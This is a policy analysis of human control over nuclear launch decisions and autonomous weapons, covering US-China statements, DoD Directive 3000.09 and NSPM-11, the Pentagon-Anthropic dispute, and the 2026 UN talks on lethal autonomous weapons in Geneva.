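In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The agreement covers launch authority but leaves both countries free to use AI for sensing and advising.

American law takes a similar approach. The defence authorisation act for 2025 includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision does not ban AI from warning systems.

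Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for its president. It also lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia as a condition that could justify nuclear use, so an error in a warning system could still have serious consequences. Russia has not joined a statement on AI like the one by Biden and Xi.

The exchanges of late 2026 were broader but vaguer. In their accounts of Xi's September meeting with President Trump, China said that "AI must be kept under human control", while the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to War on the Rocks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that word of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

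The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account again mentioned human control of AI but gave no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. That article also raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each attack.

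On 19 November Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI. The 2024 statement therefore remains the clearest commitment between China and the United States on nuclear use, and neither it nor the later exchanges let outsiders verify compliance.

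### More time or false confidence

Better sensing could give leaders more time by detecting a launch sooner and by exposing a false alarm before anyone wakes the president. In June 1980 one display listed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. Software that compared that list with the sensor data could have rejected it within a second.

Podvig doubts that keeping a person in the loop would protect against a more convincing error. The officers in 1980 could see that the sensors showed no attack, but they still gave weight to random numbers on a screen. He asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. Calling NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion.

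Hart and Goldwater judged the same events more favourably, concluding that people had correctly evaluated the bad data and prevented any irrevocable step, and that the United States had not come close to nuclear war. They were right about the outcome, but the 33-minute alert supports Podvig's concern. If officers took that long to stand down from an alarm they had soon recognised as false, they might do worse with one that looked real.

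The repairs after 1980 suggest how to benefit from better sensing with less false confidence. Engineers added a display so that NORAD could see what its equipment was sending to the other command posts, which it could not do before. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. AI could help in the same way if it points out disagreements and leaves the original data visible, instead of merging everything into a single probability of attack.

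### Forces that can wait

A government that can retaliate after an attack doesn't have to act on a warning. Suppose a country has 400 warheads in silos and 600 on submarines at sea. If it waits during a real attack and loses 90 percent of the warheads in silos, it still has 640. Launching early would not stop the incoming missiles, and if the country launches on the computer's confirmation in the earlier example, there is an 89 percent chance that it has started a nuclear war by mistake.

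Submarines give leaders time to decide only while the submarines remain hard to find. The leaders, or successors with legal authority, also need to survive and be able to send orders. Airborne command posts and separate communication links help them do so.

Some critics of American policy want to take land-based missiles off high alert so that nobody could launch them within minutes of a false warning. Opponents worry that an attacker could destroy the missiles before crews made them ready again, or that returning them to alert in a crisis would look threatening. A government could more easily accept the risk of losing these missiles if enough of its submarines would survive an attack.

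Protective measures can also alarm an opponent. Bombers that start their engines to escape a strike may look as if they are preparing to attack. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. The National Security Archive reports that an official would not rule it out. A country can reduce this danger by keeping enough of its forces protected all the time, so it does not have to move them when a warning arrives.

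## Rules on delegating force

The promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons don't cover other weapons. One of the most detailed public rules for those weapons is a US Defense Department directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive revised, and no new text appears to be public. In Geneva, governments agreed on 21 November to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, but they left open whether it will be legally binding.

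### What the US directive requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. The revised version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

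This rule does not require a human in the loop, because people can exercise judgment before an attack begins. A captain who switches a Phalanx gun to automatic mode as missiles approach has judged that the danger justifies it, although nobody approves each shot. An officer who approves a target every few seconds without reading the file is in the loop but exercises very little judgment.

The directive allows autonomous weapons only if the armed forces test them against realistic enemy countermeasures, train the operators and have lawyers review the weapons. Each weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get new input from an operator.

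The directive lists jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of failure, so engineers have to plan for them. But it calls only for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and gives no figure for those levels.

British policy is similarly flexible. Since 2022 it has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which can mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance. A British government could therefore let software select more of the targets, a step reportedly under debate in Britain, without changing the wording of its policy.

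### Which weapons need senior review

The Pentagon's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces put it into use. The Pentagon's head of research must also approve it the first time, and the head of acquisition must also approve it the second time.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this review. The exemption also covers supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base, a crewed ship or vehicle, or a deployed drone against equipment such as incoming missiles, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. The directive doesn't apply at all to cyber tools, mines, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or systems that are not weapons.

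The table applies these rules to systems from earlier sections. The classifications are inferences from the directive's wording, not Pentagon decisions.

| System | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers until impact | Manually guided munition, outside the directive | No |
| Drone that follows a truck a person chose | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Ship's automatic gun firing at missiles while the crew supervises | Supervised local defence | No |
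| Jammer that chooses its own response to a radar | Non-lethal force against equipment | No |
| Drone that finds and attacks trucks without a link | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |
| Targeting software such as Maven | Not a weapon, outside the directive | No |

The exemption for defensive weapons fits the cases where people have the least time to decide. It covers only weapons that target equipment, not people, and that someone can stop. It is also limited to local defence, so an orbital Golden Dome interceptor that fired automatically would probably need senior review.

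A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures become "substantially" different from those that officials approved. This rule could be hard to apply to software that learns in combat, because many small changes may add up to a substantial one. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, which is most likely to arise in a war.

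Whether a weapon is exempt also depends on how the Pentagon intends to use it. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to attack. The same aircraft could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on its settings and the unit's orders.

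### A drone that loses its link

Suppose an operator selects a truck on the screen, a jammer cuts the link, and the drone follows the truck and hits it. Under the directive, this attack is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, because terminal guidance towards a target the operator selected doesn't count as selecting a new one. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 was similar. According to Just Security, operators chose the targets at Russian airfields, and the drones could continue after losing their signal.

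Suppose the drone loses sight of the truck and attacks another one. If its designers intended it to attack the second truck, it is an autonomous weapon and needs review. If the software confused the two trucks, the directive calls the result an "unintended engagement". An investigator who finds only the burnt-out second truck might not be able to tell which of these happened.

The directive also lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as all tanks of one model. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one.

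A time limit on each approval would help. Tanks that scatter at 20 km/h could be anywhere within 6.7 km after 20 minutes, an area of about 140 square kilometres, compared with 1.4 square kilometres after two minutes. The search area grows with the square of the time since approval, and a larger area leaves more ground in which the drones might find the wrong tanks.

A drone without a link can obey the directive's rule on time and area. It can't ask an operator for new input, so it must end the attack when it reaches a limit, and engineers can program it to do so. If the truck's driver surrenders before then, nobody can call off the attack, but the directive already accepts "fire and forget" weapons that nobody can recall.

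### The order to revise the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires it to review the new version every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed. A drone without a communications link doesn't meet that definition in flight, though engineers could correct its software before it flies again.

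The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon had not released a revised directive by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which summarises a Washington Post report. No revised text appears to have become public since, so the 2023 version is the latest public one, though the Pentagon may have finished an update without publishing it.

In April the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which people initiate actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

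A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The statement fits the doctrine, which describes the future, but is harder to reconcile with automatic air defences unless the official meant to exclude weapons that follow older, hand-written rules.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the short deadline in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that the United States could lose the use of bases or airspace in an allied country after an accident there, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily tested weapon into causing such an accident. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied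 this risk and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

The 2003 Patriot shootdowns support his concern about friendly fire, since both involved equipment with known faults. He gives no example of an enemy deliberately causing such an accident, but decoys and false radio signals make it plausible. The letter warns about what an update might do, and was written before the text of one existed.

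### Treating targeting software as a weapon

The directive's definitions focus on the weapon that carries out the attack. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the important decision is moving to the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns weapons to them. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human action, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one.

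This would close a gap. If a program chose 50 buildings and sent each set of coordinates to an ordinary missile, no person would have chosen the targets. But a reviewer who looked at the missiles one at a time would find nothing autonomous, because each would only be flying to a fixed point.

The proposal's new definition of an autonomous weapon wouldn't cover Maven, because people still formally approve its targets. Bondar and Mande also say the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That is much broader and, read literally, might include a program that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. A narrower rule could cover software that proposes, ranks or assigns targets. The Pentagon would then have to test Maven under realistic conditions, which could include old records like the one behind the Minab strike.

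Bondar and Mande want the United States to experiment with autonomous weapons now, because Russia is already learning from using them.

### Whether the Pentagon follows its own guidance

On 14 October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of military AI projects. Its staff surveyed one official from each of 10 of the more than 300 projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects included weapons and tools for finding targets, processing surveillance and supporting decisions.

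Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage.

The sample is too small to show how common these problems are. Even if GAO had chosen the ten projects at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 percent. The staffing figures are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a sample. The office that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three of those posts by February 2026. The Pentagon agreed to clarify the responsibilities of the office that oversees AI rules and to address the staff shortage,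 but had done neither by 22 October.

The Pentagon is creating a large organisation to buy and use drones, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is supposed to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to nominate its commander by 7 January. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

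The command's name can mislead, because its approved mission is to supply "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and an unmanned aircraft may still have a pilot on the ground. The existing directive would apply to the command's weapons, but it assigns the main duties for testing and legal review to the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. If the new command develops its own weapons, a revised directive should give the command the same duties.

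### The dispute with Anthropic

A company can also try to limit delegation by restricting how customers use its software. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over several issues, including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon later moved to stop using Claude.

NSPM-11 turned the government's side of this argument into general policy. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or materially change an AI system on which American forces depend without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), interprets this as aimed at companies that want to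 limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum doesn't mention Anthropic, and it is unclear whether the company and the Pentagon have since settled their dispute.

The government has good reason not to want a supplier to be able to switch off software during a battle. But without that ability, a company has no technical way to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. It would have to rely on a contract, and it might know nothing about the secret operations in which its software was used.

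### What the Geneva experts agreed

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a list of elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

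The text discussed at the UN talks describes autonomous weapons, restricts systems that can't comply with the laws of war and affirms that compliance requires human judgement and control, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In an automatic UN transcript, the chair of the talks explains that the description depends on what a system can do, not on why someone designed it. A drone that can choose its own targets would therefore be covered even if its maker called that function a backup.

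The chair also said that the people planning or carrying out an attack must themselves determine the "specific group of targets", for example a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system decides which objects to attack, the system counts as autonomous. This is close to the Pentagon's distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank, and leaves the same doubt about a formation that has scattered.

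The experts removed several safeguards from earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also omits ethics and the design and development of weapons, and refers only to the laws of war rather than international law as a whole. IANS reports that the experts also deleted a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

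The evidence for these deletions is good. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, commented on the draft in August and referred to a paragraph that required all four of the missing qualities (ICRC, 2026). The evidence about who removed them is a little weaker because the meetings were closed. The Washington Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, who said that American and Russian diplomats had insisted on the changes. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, also names the two countries.

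Losing traceability could matter most after a mistake. If a drone hits a bus, investigators need to know what its camera recorded, how the software classified the bus and what limits the operator set. The laws of war still forbid attacks on civilians, but without these records a government could more easily say that it can't reconstruct what happened.

### Treaty supporters and opponents

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. The laws of war already require armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Both countries want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Israel also opposed a mandate for binding rules.

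Türkiye, which makes and exports military drones, also opposes a binding treaty. Its delegate said the September text shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct human control, or as preventing a system from acting within limits that a person has already authorised. That reading would allow a jammed drone to continue its attack.

Supporters of a treaty reply that general duties don't tell a commander how much control is enough. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, argues that governments should agree on rules before the weapons become established in military practice. It also warns of unlawful killings for which nobody is held responsible. The UN human rights office fears that weapons aimed at people could spread to armed groups and criminals, according to News' *Why is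 the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its position mainly on unpredictability. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict and those that target people directly. It would limit other autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A house becomes a military objective only if soldiers use it, and software would have to judge what they were doing there.

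Existing law already covers a drone that attacks a school, as opponents of new rules point out. But there is no agreement on whether that law allows a drone to search for scattered tanks, so more specific rules would be useful even if they banned nothing new.

### The decision of 21 November

Before the convention's review conference in November, Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, for instance as a new protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

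Reports differ on how many countries support new rules, partly because they count different things. In September, 76 countries backed negotiations on binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, or 55 percent of its members. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, gives about 100 supporters in November. The Red Cross says 163 countries backed a UN General Assembly committee's call in October to negotiate an instrument.

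The convention works by consensus, so a majority can't overrule an objection. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with landmines in 1997, but the countries that most want autonomous weapons could refuse to join. The new mandate keeps those countries in the talks and lets them weaken the result, as the September session showed.

### Following the rules without a link or time

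The table compares five possible rules. Some are already policy, and others are proposals or come from the drafts.

| Rule | With no link | With only seconds | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every attack | Only if approval came before the link failed | Often not against missiles | Partly, from wreckage and records |
| "Appropriate" human judgment | Yes, if people set limits beforehand | Yes | Hardly, because the standard is vague |
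| Stay within a set time and area, or stop | Yes, if the drone can still navigate | Yes | Partly, from flight records |
| People review targets that AI identifies | Only before launch | No for missiles, yes for most buildings | Partly, from records |
| No weapons that target people | Yes, but software can misidentify a target | Yes, with the same risk | Partly, from captured software |

A requirement for human approval is hardest to follow in missile defence. The crew in the earlier example had 8 to 16 seconds to approve a launch, which wasn't enough time to investigate the target. An international rule could copy the American directive's exception for supervised defence against incoming equipment. The exception wouldn't weaken the rule for planned air strikes, where the attacker chooses the timetable and can add reviewers.

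Jamming poses a different problem, because the drone may have plenty of time but no way to contact anyone. As with an uncrewed wingman, a rule could give it a short time to finish an attack on a target a person has already selected. Forbidding all attacks would give the opponent more reason to jam, but if the drone could choose new targets, the opponent could decide when human control ends by jamming it.

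Limits on time and area also depend on navigation. A drone that loses satellite signals may stray outside its permitted area without detecting the error. With the 2 percent navigation error from the earlier example, it could be 1 km off after flying 50 km. Engineers would need to leave at least that much distance between the permitted area and the nearest town, or make the drone abort when its position estimate becomes too uncertain.

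### Checking whether governments comply

The Pentagon can check its own weapons by inspecting code, running tests and reading records, and the directive requires technology that its personnel can audit. Outsiders have much less information and may not know whether a weapon received a waiver. No inspector can tell whether an officer's judgment was "appropriate" without knowing what the officer saw and how long the officer had to decide.

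International inspection is even harder when a software setting may be the only thing that makes a weapon autonomous. Türkiye also said nothing in the September text should require countries to share source code or training data. Governments have military secrets to protect, but inspectors who can't see the code or data would have to rely on demonstrations arranged by the weapon's owner.

Examining wreckage, as investigators did with Russia's V2U and Molniya drones, can partly show whether a country follows the rules. Investigators could use a list of target types like the one in the Molniya's computer to check compliance with a ban on targeting people. If one in 20 of a country's drones broke a rule in a way that wreckage reveals, investigators would need to examine 59 randomly chosen wrecks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. But the wrecks available to investigators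 aren't a random sample, and an army that expects an inspection can encrypt or erase the data on a drone's computer.

This kind of evidence also arrives after the attack, so it is more useful for assigning responsibility than for reassuring a country during a crisis.
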